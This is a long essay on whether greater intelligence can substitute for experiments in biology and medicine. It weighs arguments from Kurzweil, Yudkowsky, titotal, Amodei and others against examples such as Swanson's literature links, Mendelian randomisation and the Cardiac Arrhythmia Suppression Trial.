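In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises their argument that the software for such an AI would require a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate one, or something equivalent built from scratch. They expected the understanding to come slowly because of a "complexity brake". The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress, and the more complicated their theories become. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which knowing a bird's complete anatomy would not tell an engineer how it flies.

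Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate that it could take about 10 million years to work out the interactions among two million neurons in the visual cortex. But Koch also suggested that modules could make the task manageable, as they do for engineers studying circuits with a huge number of components. Two million neurons make two trillion pairs. If the neurons fell into 20,000 modules of 100 each, researchers could study the pairs inside each module and then the pairs of modules, about 300 million in all. Experiments would have to determine whether the brain divides up so neatly.

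Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen hadn't read his book. His main argument about complexity was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, which take up about 800 million bytes, and Kurzweil estimated that they compress to about 50 million because so much of the sequence repeats. Ten years earlier, in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had put the figure at 23 million. Since a list of all the brain's connections would be about a million times longer than the genome, he concluded that the genome contains instructions for a process that starts with random wiring and then organises itself.

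PZ Myers, a developmental biologist, had already attacked this argument in 2010. His text on Gizmodo, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, argues that the genome is the data and the program is the organism's development, in which genes, cells and surroundings all affect one another. Another version of the post, *Ray Kurzweil does not understand brain* (2010), objects that nobody could derive a brain from protein sequences without knowing the history of billions of interacting cells. A follow-up, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), compares Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in a computer chip and concludes that all the software must be simple.

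Kurzweil was right that if the genome holds 50 million bytes, it can't specify the brain's hundred trillion connections one by one. They must come from general rules, along with chance and experience, so there is some hope of finding the rules. But the 50 million bytes don't include a description of the fertilised egg and womb that carry out the instructions, so anyone working from the genome alone would have to describe those too.

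A short description can also take an enormous amount of work to carry out. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure of description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given result, however long that program takes to run. Rule 110 can be written in eight bits and run for a billion years. Wolfram likewise suspects that nature's rules are often extremely simple even where their consequences are not.

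Finding a short description can be even harder. A password of 20 random letters fits on a label, but someone guessing it would face about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. Biologists are better off, because they have the whole text of the genome. But they don't know most of the rules by which cells turn it into a brain, and they can't tell from the genome's length how many experiments they will need to find those rules.

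Myers called protein folding an essential first step that nobody had solved, and predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to list all of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right about the functions, although by the end of that year an AI system could predict most proteins' shapes. The brake Allen and Greaves described may be real, but AI researchers have mostly avoided it, and AI has since advanced a very long way without a detailed understanding of the brain.

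### Rosen's closed loop

Everyone in that quarrel assumed that a good enough model of an organism could exist. Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, denied this in *Life Itself* (1991). One of his premises is that an organism produces all of its own producers. Enzymes build a cell's parts, other enzymes build those enzymes, and the chain eventually loops back on itself, whereas a car is built by a factory outside it. His other premise is that no mechanism, meaning anything a computer could simulate completely, can contain such a loop. He concluded that organisms aren't mechanisms and that no computer model can capture everything about one.

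Most critics dispute the premise about mechanisms. Computers have no general problem with loops of this kind. Programmers routinely use a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, to translate its own code. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a computable model with the kind of closure Rosen described, though some of Rosen's defenders deny that it captures what he meant.

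Rosen's conclusion also matters less for prediction than it seems to. A simulated cell, like a compiler, would run on a computer that somebody else built, so in a sense neither makes itself. Although that might be a reason to deny that the simulated cell is alive, it gives no reason to expect the simulation to get the size of a tumour wrong. Rosen allowed that partial models of organisms could be useful.

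### Evolution without laws

Longo also co-wrote the best-known argument that biology cannot have laws like those of physics, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012). The argument is roughly as follows.

1. To write a law of motion, a physicist first has to fix the set of possible states, such as all the positions and speeds that a planet could have.
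2. Evolution keeps creating new features that matter for survival, and nobody can list them in advance.
3. Without that list, nobody can write equations of motion for evolution.
4. Therefore no law entails how life evolves.

Kauffman's usual example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that controls a fish's depth and probably evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. No one studying those lungs would have listed "controls depth in water" as a variable. Swim bladders also gave other creatures a new place to live. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman say that the lung enabled these developments rather than caused them.

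One can object that the possible states are easy to list at the level of molecules. There are exactly 4^1000 DNA sequences of a thousand letters, and any that evolution produces will be on the list. The three would presumably answer that such a list is useless because it doesn't show which sequences will matter or why. That is true for forecasting the next hundred million years of life, but someone who only wants to know whether a bacterium will survive an antibiotic doesn't need to name every function its genes might one day acquire.

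Their claim that evolution has no causes depends on their definition, which requires a cause to produce its effect according to a law. By a more ordinary standard, something is a cause if changing it changes the result. EGFR meets that standard in colorectal cancer, because blocking it makes vemurafenib work better.

The conclusion is about the history of life and is much weaker when applied to a single patient. Tumours evolve over months rather than geological ages, and mostly by altering genes they already have, so doctors can foresee some of the changes, as with KRAS. A tumour may still escape by a route nobody has thought of, but a model that covers the common routes would help most patients, and researchers could learn what to add from the unexpected cases.

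### Exact models and adequate ones

The broadest claim comes from *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur with a background in biochemistry and mathematics, and the philosopher Barry Smith. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the book. His review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), lays out the argument in steps, which are shortened below.

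1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. Engineers can only achieve human-level intelligence by emulating the brain in software, which requires a model that predicts what it does.
3. No mathematical model can predict what a complex system does.
4. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith's book is about AI, but if no model can predict a complex system, then none can predict a cell or a tumour either. Rapaport's main objection is that they show at most a practical impossibility. They go through the known types of mathematical model and argue that none of them fits, but they don't show that nobody can ever invent another type, which they would need to do to prove that such a model is impossible.

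He also notices that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to predict. This makes their claim about complex systems nearly true by definition, but they still have to prove that the brain is one. The same problem arises in biology. The bacterial growth laws predict how much a useless protein slows *E. coli* down, so either models can sometimes predict complex systems or *E. coli* isn't one. If it isn't, then nobody can know whether a tumour is complex in this sense until people have tried to model it.

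Landgrebe and Smith also give reasons that don't depend on the definition. One is that a complex system's behaviour depends on its more distant history, not just the last step or two. This makes modelling harder, but a modeller can often include the history, or whatever traces it has left, in the description of the present. For example, biologists can measure chemical marks on a cell's DNA that record some of what has happened to the cell. Another reason is that averages over a complex system lose information. This is true of response rates in drug trials, but a doctor still does better knowing the rate than not knowing it.

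Much of the disagreement is about how good a model has to be. Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine to replace people in complex tasks, and they want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that human drivers have never been that reliable, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be worth having, even if some of its accidents were of a new kind. Similarly, he argues that an AI system may only need to produce the same results as a person, which it can do without copying the steps the person's brain takes.

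How much error a doctor can tolerate depends on what she has to decide. If one drug would shrink a tumour by 60% and another by 30%, she could still pick the better drug using a model that was wrong by up to 14 percentage points about each. But she couldn't use the same model to decide whether it was safe to stop treatment, because a few surviving cells can be enough for the tumour to grow back.

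## What can be inferred from data already collected

Even an inexact model of a tumour has to be built from data. Biologists have published tens of millions of papers, and hospitals and databases hold far more measurements than anyone has studied. Those with the most faith in intelligence alone think a good enough reasoner could infer most of what medicine needs from this record. Whether that is plausible depends on how much undiscovered information the record contains.

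### A message from the stars

The best-known argument for this view is "That Alien Message", a short story that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2008. It imagines a world in which the average IQ is 140 and Einsteins are common. One night the stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and people on Earth read the changes as a string of bits. The string stops after about seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits. Physicists and code-breakers work out that it is a picture, but ten years later they still have two main theories of what it shows. Then a second picture arrives and fits only one of them. They have to correct that theory after the third picture, but they can predict the fifth almost exactly.

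The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens, for whom ten years is a moment, stand for us. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame and consider it a serious hypothesis, though perhaps not the leading one.

One bit of data can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. At best, then, 30 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits. A reasoner who rules out only a quarter of the possibilities with each bit needs about 72 bits. Human scientists learn far more slowly than this from raw data, so it may be possible to learn much faster than they do.

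The bits must be relevant to the question, though, and most of the bits in a webcam frame describe the apple's skin. The story is also a weaker case for intelligence alone than it seems, because its humans learn to manipulate the aliens' world by reading the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments, and by getting alien laboratories to make proteins for them.

### Apples on a webcam

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, replied that a reasoner could work out from a few frames that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object falling with constant acceleration. After that, each new frame adds almost nothing. Under Newton's law, all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly approach each other, which if anything counts against the law.

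The attraction exists but is far too small to see. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms, half a metre apart, it is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

The gravitational attraction between the apples would move each one about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, the width of a dozen or so atoms. (Because of an arithmetic slip, titotal's figure is about a tenth of this.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a beam hanging from a wire, and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

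Several other explanations fit the video at least as well. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To prefer Newton's law, the reasoner would have to suppose that something out of view is about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. titotal also asks readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics made by programs that contain neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

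Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be among the candidates, and these objections don't refute that. A reasoner who had explored enough mathematics might well list it among thousands of other theories. But a theory on a long list is of little use until some observation makes it more likely than the rest, and biologists can already list more possible causes of drug resistance than they can test.

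### What Einstein already had

Yudkowsky returned to Einstein in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the book's website, they grant that fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but argue that existing data often contain the answer. They write that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, until astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight during the eclipse of 1919. In their view the delay held up nothing, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

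Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. titotal gives 38, the original estimate from 1859. In November 1915 Einstein found that his equations gave 43 with no adjustable parameters, so the case for them was already strong before the eclipse.

Einstein had considerable data to work from when he developed general relativity, including two centuries of planetary observations and laws of electricity and magnetism that rested on decades of experiments. He also knew that all materials fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Einstein began in 1907 with the thought that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. The accelerating spaceship is the same idea in reverse, since its passengers can't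 tell acceleration from gravity. This ambiguity was Einstein's main clue because he knew how exactly it held, whereas it would baffle someone with only a webcam.

Einstein also got wrong answers before reaching his final theory. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, half the right value. His 1913 theory gave Mercury an extra shift of 18 arcseconds instead of 43, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it. If Anyone Builds It mentions a wait of eight years, which fits the 1911 prediction, since the final theory was tested after only three and a half. Astronomers set out to measure the bending in 1914, but the First World War stopped them. A successful measurement would have contradicted the theory Einstein held at the time.

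Einstein's success is still evidence for the boldest thesis. He spent eight years thinking, did no experiments on gravity, and checked his result against a number astronomers had known since the 1880s. A faster thinker might have needed only months. But he had very precise measurements, and he worked on a subject where one law explains nearly everything. A biologist who finds that a drug works less well than expected also has an anomaly, but any of several hundred proteins might be responsible.

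### What analysis cannot add

In an interview with Nautilus, the complexity scientist David Krakauer defines ignorance as a lack of data, which no amount of cleverness can make up for. Information theory has an exact version of this. If *D* is the data, *Y* is the outcome, and *f*(*D*) is the result of any analysis of the data, then

*I*(*Y*; *f*(*D*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *D*).

An analysis cannot contain more information about the outcome than the data it uses. Irreducible error describes the same limit in terms of prediction error rather than bits.

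If a reasoner combines the data with other things she knows, those count as part of *D*. The inequality also doesn't limit how much people have overlooked in the data. Doctors photographed retinas for decades without realising that the pictures could be used to tell a patient's sex. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported training a neural network on retinal photographs from more than 284,000 people. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time.

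### Three explanations for the same numbers

Even plentiful, accurate data about the right variables may not be enough to answer a question. In *Position*, the statistician Tyler McCormick (2026) calls a question identified if every explanation that fits the evidence and the stated assumptions leads to the same answer. Questions about causes are often not identified.

Suppose researchers measure a protein, A, in many people and record who has a disease, B. For every hundred people, they find the following.

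| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| High A | 41 | 9 |
| Low A | 9 | 41 |

The disease affects 82% of people with high A and 18% of people with low A. Perhaps A causes B: half of people happen to have high A, and it raises their risk from 18% to 82%. Perhaps B causes A: half of people happen to get the disease, and it raises their chance of having high A from 18% to 82%. Or an infection, which half of people have, might cause both. If 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people have high A, and the same percentages separately get the disease, the share with both is

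0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41,

exactly as in the table. The three explanations differ only in what would happen if someone intervened.

| Explanation | Disease rate if a drug keeps A low in everyone | Share with high A if a vaccine prevents the disease | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 18% | 50% | Develop the drug |
| B causes A | 50% | 18% | Don't develop the drug |
| An infection causes both | 50% | 50% | Treat the infection instead |

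Measuring another million people would make the percentages more precise, but neither that nor a cleverer analysis of the same two columns would support one explanation over the others.

Reginald Raye concludes in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* that even a superintelligence sealed in a room with all the data humanity has ever collected would have to leave and intervene. This is true of some questions, but the three explanations are equally plausible only to someone who has nothing except the table. Humanity's data include the results of many interventions, and a reasoner may also know that A rises years before the first symptoms, which would make it unlikely that B causes A.

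When existing data fit two theories equally well, the choice between them sometimes doesn't matter in practice. McCormick discusses the nineteenth-century dispute over whether bad air or germs caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, because sewage both smells and carries germs. Removing sewage made sense under either theory, so people could decide to do it before anyone knew the mechanism. The choice did matter for whether to drink water that smelled clean.

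### Breaking a tie without an experiment

The physician John Snow found a way to test the two theories against each other during London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, one from a part of the Thames full of sewage and the other from further upstream, so neighbours breathed the same air but drank different water. Cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses among the first company's customers and 37 per 10,000 among the second's. Nobody had planned this as an experiment. But the death records didn't name the water company, so Snow and an assistant had to go door to door to find out.

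Inheritance also provides natural experiments, because chance determines which of a parent's genetic variants a child gets. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain variant have high A, compared with 40% of other people. If A causes disease B, about 56% of people with the variant should get the disease, compared with 44% of other people. If the disease raises A, or if an infection causes both, the rate should be 50% in both groups. A researcher who already has genetic data and medical records can compare these rates without treating anyone.

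C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, is probably a marker of heart disease rather than a cause. People with more of it have more heart disease, so lowering it had looked like a promising treatment. In 2011 the C Reactive Protein Coronary Heart Disease Genetics Collaboration analysed data on about 194,000 people. A given rise in the protein was associated with about a third more heart disease, but people whose genetic variants produced the same rise had no extra risk.

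Inherited variants are better at showing whether a treatment could work than how well it will. The gene PCSK9 raises LDL cholesterol, and some people inherit a copy that doesn't work. In 2006 Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported that Black Americans with such a copy had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without one. A drug that blocks the PCSK9 protein later lowered LDL by 59% in a trial of more than 27,000 patients, but reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by only 15% over about two years. The people with the variant had low cholesterol all their lives, while the patients in the trial already had diseased arteries.

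The method also fails if the variant affects the disease by some other route. Genetic data can give only limited help in finding out whether a new compound has an unexpected second target, because nobody has inherited the compound's effects.

### How round the ball is

François Chollet doubts that any reasoner could be much better than clever people. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence, roughly, as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, a definition meant for comparing AI systems with each other and with humans. In March 2026 he compared intelligence to a ball that can only get so round, calling it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He thinks clever people are not quite at the bound, but that people can get most of machines' other advantages, such as speed and perfect recall, by using tools. If he is right, a far more advanced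 reasoner would get only a little more out of the same data.

A coin shows when this is right. In 2017 Yudkowsky answered an earlier essay by Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, and one of his examples was Laplace's rule. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Suppose that a coin lands heads 73% of the time. Over a thousand flips, someone who follows the rule without knowing this predicts only about half a percent worse, measured in bits, than someone who knew it from the start. That leaves very little room to improve on the rule for this coin. But if the flips repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule reveals only that a third of them are heads, while a person soon spots the pattern and predicts every flip from then on.

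Efficiency therefore has a limit for any given set of patterns, but a reasoner who can recognise more kinds of pattern may do far better with the same data. Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, thinks biology has many patterns that people can't recognise. A person can consider only about seven things at once, even with 500 variables written in a notebook. Under the parity rule, for instance, someone who looks at seven switches at a time will see only noise.

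However, a laptop can find the parity rule by solving a set of equations with software that people wrote, which supports Chollet's point about tools. Noahpinion replies that people who work together are still limited to patterns they can explain to each other. Towell's main example is AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein shapes, although it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. If AlphaFold counts as a tool, Chollet could be right about intelligence even if machines can get much more out of existing data than people have.

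Clifford Sosin claims in "Maybe Intelligence Ain't All That" that reasoning produces no new facts. Sébastien, in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, summarises him as saying that filling the gaps between known facts is enough in law, coding and mathematics, where the rules are consistent. In biology, Sosin thinks, reasoning can't replace testing. If "fact" means an observation, then reasoning produces no new facts almost by definition. But people also use the word for any truth that is new to them, and filling a gap between two observations can produce one.

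### Connections nobody had made

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that some gaps in medical knowledge could be filled by reading published papers. Papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold, reported that patients often had unusually thick blood and sticky platelets. Other papers reported that fish oil made blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's. In 1989 a trial with 32 patients found that fish oil delayed attacks in the cold, though only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

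In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between magnesium and migraine. The physiologist Burton Altura had already suggested a link in 1985. Of two trials published in 1996, one found that magnesium reduced the number of attacks and the other found no benefit.

Every fact Swanson used in the fish oil case was already in a library, so what had been missing was clearly thought. But a few successes don't show how many equally plausible links would fail. Suppose that a disease has 50 known features, each linked to 100 substances, and that 1% of the resulting 5,000 candidates work. A reader who accepts 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones has 540 to test, of which one in 12 works. A better reader who accepts just as many good candidates but only 1% of the bad ones has about 95 to test, of which nearly half work. She still needs trials, but far fewer for each success, as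 the moderate thesis predicts.

### A chip with nothing hidden

In their 2017 paper, "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of the chip that could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because they had the complete wiring diagram and could record all 3,510 transistors at every moment, they had every measurement they could want.

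"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" applied neuroscience methods to a simulated chip running three video games. One method was to remove each transistor in turn, much as biologists switch off genes. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped only one game. Each transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two digits, which one game may need when the others don't, but a naive researcher might have concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. The other methods, including a search for correlations between transistors, found some real structure but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

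More data of the same kind would not have helped, because there was nothing left to measure. Engineers can explain the chip from the same wiring diagram because they know about components such as adders and registers, so the standard methods lacked ideas. This is good evidence that biologists could be missing something in the data they already have. A cell is a harder case, though, because engineers designed the chip in separate parts with definite jobs, and nobody has a complete, noiseless recording of a cell.

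### Predicting results before seeing them

If published papers contain a lot of unused information, a machine that has read most of them should be able to predict new results. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with BrainBench, in which a language model has to pick which of two versions of a neuroscience abstract contains the real findings. The models were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for human experts, or roughly 0.31 bits per question compared with 0.05. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the results, so they were using the background and methods too. However, guessing which of two results is real is easier than producing the result, because the test has already narrowed the possibilities to two.

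Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. Survey experiments ask people to respond to text, the kind of material language models handle best.

In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how well models and human experts could predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments. In one area, a model they had trained for the task was right 64% of the time, while human experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. The model also scored about 64% on new, unpublished ideas. General-purpose models without this task-specific training did no better than chance, even though their training data included much of the same literature.

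SciPredict is a harder test, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models tested got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. They were right about 80% of the time on the results they considered most predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. Newer models may well do better, but this kind of unreliable confidence worries McCormick, who argues that language models tend to turn incompatible explanations into one fluent story.

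The strongest models of late 2026 seem better at noticing that an explanation is wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI agent gets a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of how heat moves through it, and the result of one heating experiment. The agent may design four more experiments, then must predict a measurement it is not allowed to make. Sometimes the simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint in the sample or heat escaping from its sides. In those cases, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. But they too could collect new data from the four extra experiments, each of which takes far less time than a clinical trial.

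## Whether thought can replace experiments in medicine

In medicine the last experiment is a clinical trial, in which researchers give a treatment to people and wait to see how it affects them. Developing a drug usually takes ten years or more, and most candidates fail. How much a better reasoner could help depends on what causes the delays and failures.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Amodei borrows a question from economics and asks how much extra intelligence helps when other inputs stay fixed. An air force that is short of planes gains little from extra pilots, and he thinks research can also run short of things other than thought. He lists five limits. Cells, animals and machines work at their own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics. Some systems are too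 chaotic or complex for anyone to predict much better than people do now. Laws, habits and governments obstruct research. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics.

Amodei expects superhuman AI to fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He rejects both the idea that it would solve everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He is very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one year, because he thinks researchers have to repeat experiments some minimum number of times to learn what they can't deduce.

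Amodei's forecast depends on experiments as well as intelligence. He imagines a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or human technicians run them. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering cells, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. His evidence is that the same few people tend to make them, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes.

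The history of CRISPR only partly supports him, because lack of thought explains only some of the 25 years between the discovery of its repeated DNA sequences and the editing tool. Japanese researchers came across the sequences in 1987. In the early 2000s Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, searched public databases for the stretches between the repeats, found that some matched viruses, and inferred that the system gave immunity. A better reasoner could have done this as soon as the databases contained the matches. But researchers needed experiments to confirm the immunity in 2007 and to find an essential RNA molecule in 2011, and the editing tool followed in 2012.

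In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty replies that slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology. Nearly every project in molecular biology requires putting DNA into cells, which takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, so growing a billion from one takes a month. *E. coli* can do it in ten hours, and *Vibrio natriegens*, another bacterium, in under five. Researchers can therefore shorten some delays by switching to a faster-growing organism, but they eventually have to test human drugs in people.

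Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, arguing that human failings, institutions and laws are bigger obstacles than he thinks.

### Substitutes for experiments

*If Anyone Builds It* compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast overall. But Yudkowsky and Soares think this comparison is too pessimistic, because a good thinker can also find ways to need fewer or quicker tests.

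One way to replace an experiment is to find the answer in existing data, as Einstein did with Mercury's orbit. In medicine, the best evidence that this can work comes from genetics. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues reported that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval if human genetic data linked their target to the disease. Companies could have looked up many of those links before starting a trial.

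A thinker can also replace one slow, reliable test with many quick, unreliable ones. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority verdict of 15 such tests is right 95% of the time, provided the tests' errors are independent. If a drug works in mice for a reason that doesn't apply to people, testing it on 15 groups of mice will give the same wrong answer each time.

Another suggestion is to run several tests at once and separate the results afterwards. Doctors already do a simple version of this. ISIS-2, a trial published in 1988, assigned about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks to a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither, which tested both drugs on one set of patients. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine faster equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug a researcher wants to try, or one that responds to radio signals from an AI.

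Their most interesting suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. They say that engineers gave GPS satellites one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. (On the test satellite launched in 1977, it was a single clock with a correction that engineers could switch on.) Doctors do something similar when they give a very sick patient an antibiotic that kills many kinds of bacteria, without waiting for the laboratory to identify the one responsible. This works because one drug covers most of the possibilities and the harm it does is tolerable. But cancer drugs are usually too toxic to combine against every possible cause of resistance at once.

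Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of people noticing and removing bottlenecks. Its planners expected to spend 15 years and $3 billion reading human DNA. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, largely because methods and equipment improved in its later stages. It is a fair example of ingenuity speeding up measurement, but the work didn't require waiting to see whether patients recovered or died. The 2003 sequence also left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. Researchers filled in the rest in 2022 with new instruments.

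### Faster thought and better thought

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three spent thinking and seven on experiments and trials. Infinitely fast thought would cut the total to seven years, making development about 1.4 times as fast. Thinking ten times as fast would cut it to 7.3 years, so the first tenfold improvement provides almost all the possible gain.

Better judgement about which drugs to test produces more successful drugs from the same number of candidates. If the success rate rises from 10% to 30%, a hundred candidates lead to thirty drugs instead of ten, although each one still takes ten years.

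People waiting for a treatment for one particular disease may also get it sooner. If researchers can test ten candidates in trials at once, the chance that at least one works rises from 65% to 97%. If they must test them one at a time, because each design depends on what they learned from the last, the expected number of attempts falls from ten to about three. This is the kind of gain we would expect if the moderate thesis is right.

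### Designs that have to work the first time

titotal argues that nobody can make a deduction without observations suited to it. In a design that nobody has tested, every such deduction is a possible point of failure, and the risks multiply. If a treatment depends on twenty independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them hold is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12.

A reasoner who was 99% sure of each assumption would succeed 82% of the time, but better thinking can make her that sure only if the existing data allow it.

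*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a post about molecule-sized machines, argues that an experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. New molecular machines have no such well-studied parts. Yudkowsky replied that the same style of argument would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold. Another commenter pointed out that good designs often don't depend on the details a simulation gets wrong, and that a designer can add safety margins, as bridge builders do.

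*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an optimistic calculation by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which a machine needs five subsystems and the designer has ten options for each, every one with a 50% chance of working. The chance that all ten options for a subsystem fail is about one in a thousand, so the chance that every subsystem has at least one working option is 99.5%. The calculation holds if the options fail independently and the designer can either include them all or find out which ones work. Neither condition is easy to meet in medicine. Several drugs that remove the same protein from the brain will tend to fail together if removing that protein doesn't help, and a patient can't safely take ten alternatives for every step.

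The riskiest assumptions may be ones nobody thinks to list. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse. One of his laboratory's projects was failing, and the laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaching from a rubber gasket was interfering with an enzyme.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In one well-known case, good medical reasoning led to deaths among people who had survived a heart attack. Many survivors have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these can make the heart quiver instead of pumping. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually from this quivering. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed extra beats very well, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely.

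Patient records seemed to support this reasoning. In 1982 Thomas Graboys and colleagues reported that among people with dangerous heart rhythms, those whose rhythms improved on drugs lived far longer than those whose rhythms didn't.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored, began enrolling patients in 1987. They had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or get a placebo. This design favoured the theory, because everyone in the drug group had already shown the effect that was supposed to protect them.

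In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. Debra Echt and colleagues published the full count of deaths, over an average follow-up of ten months, in 1991.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
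| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

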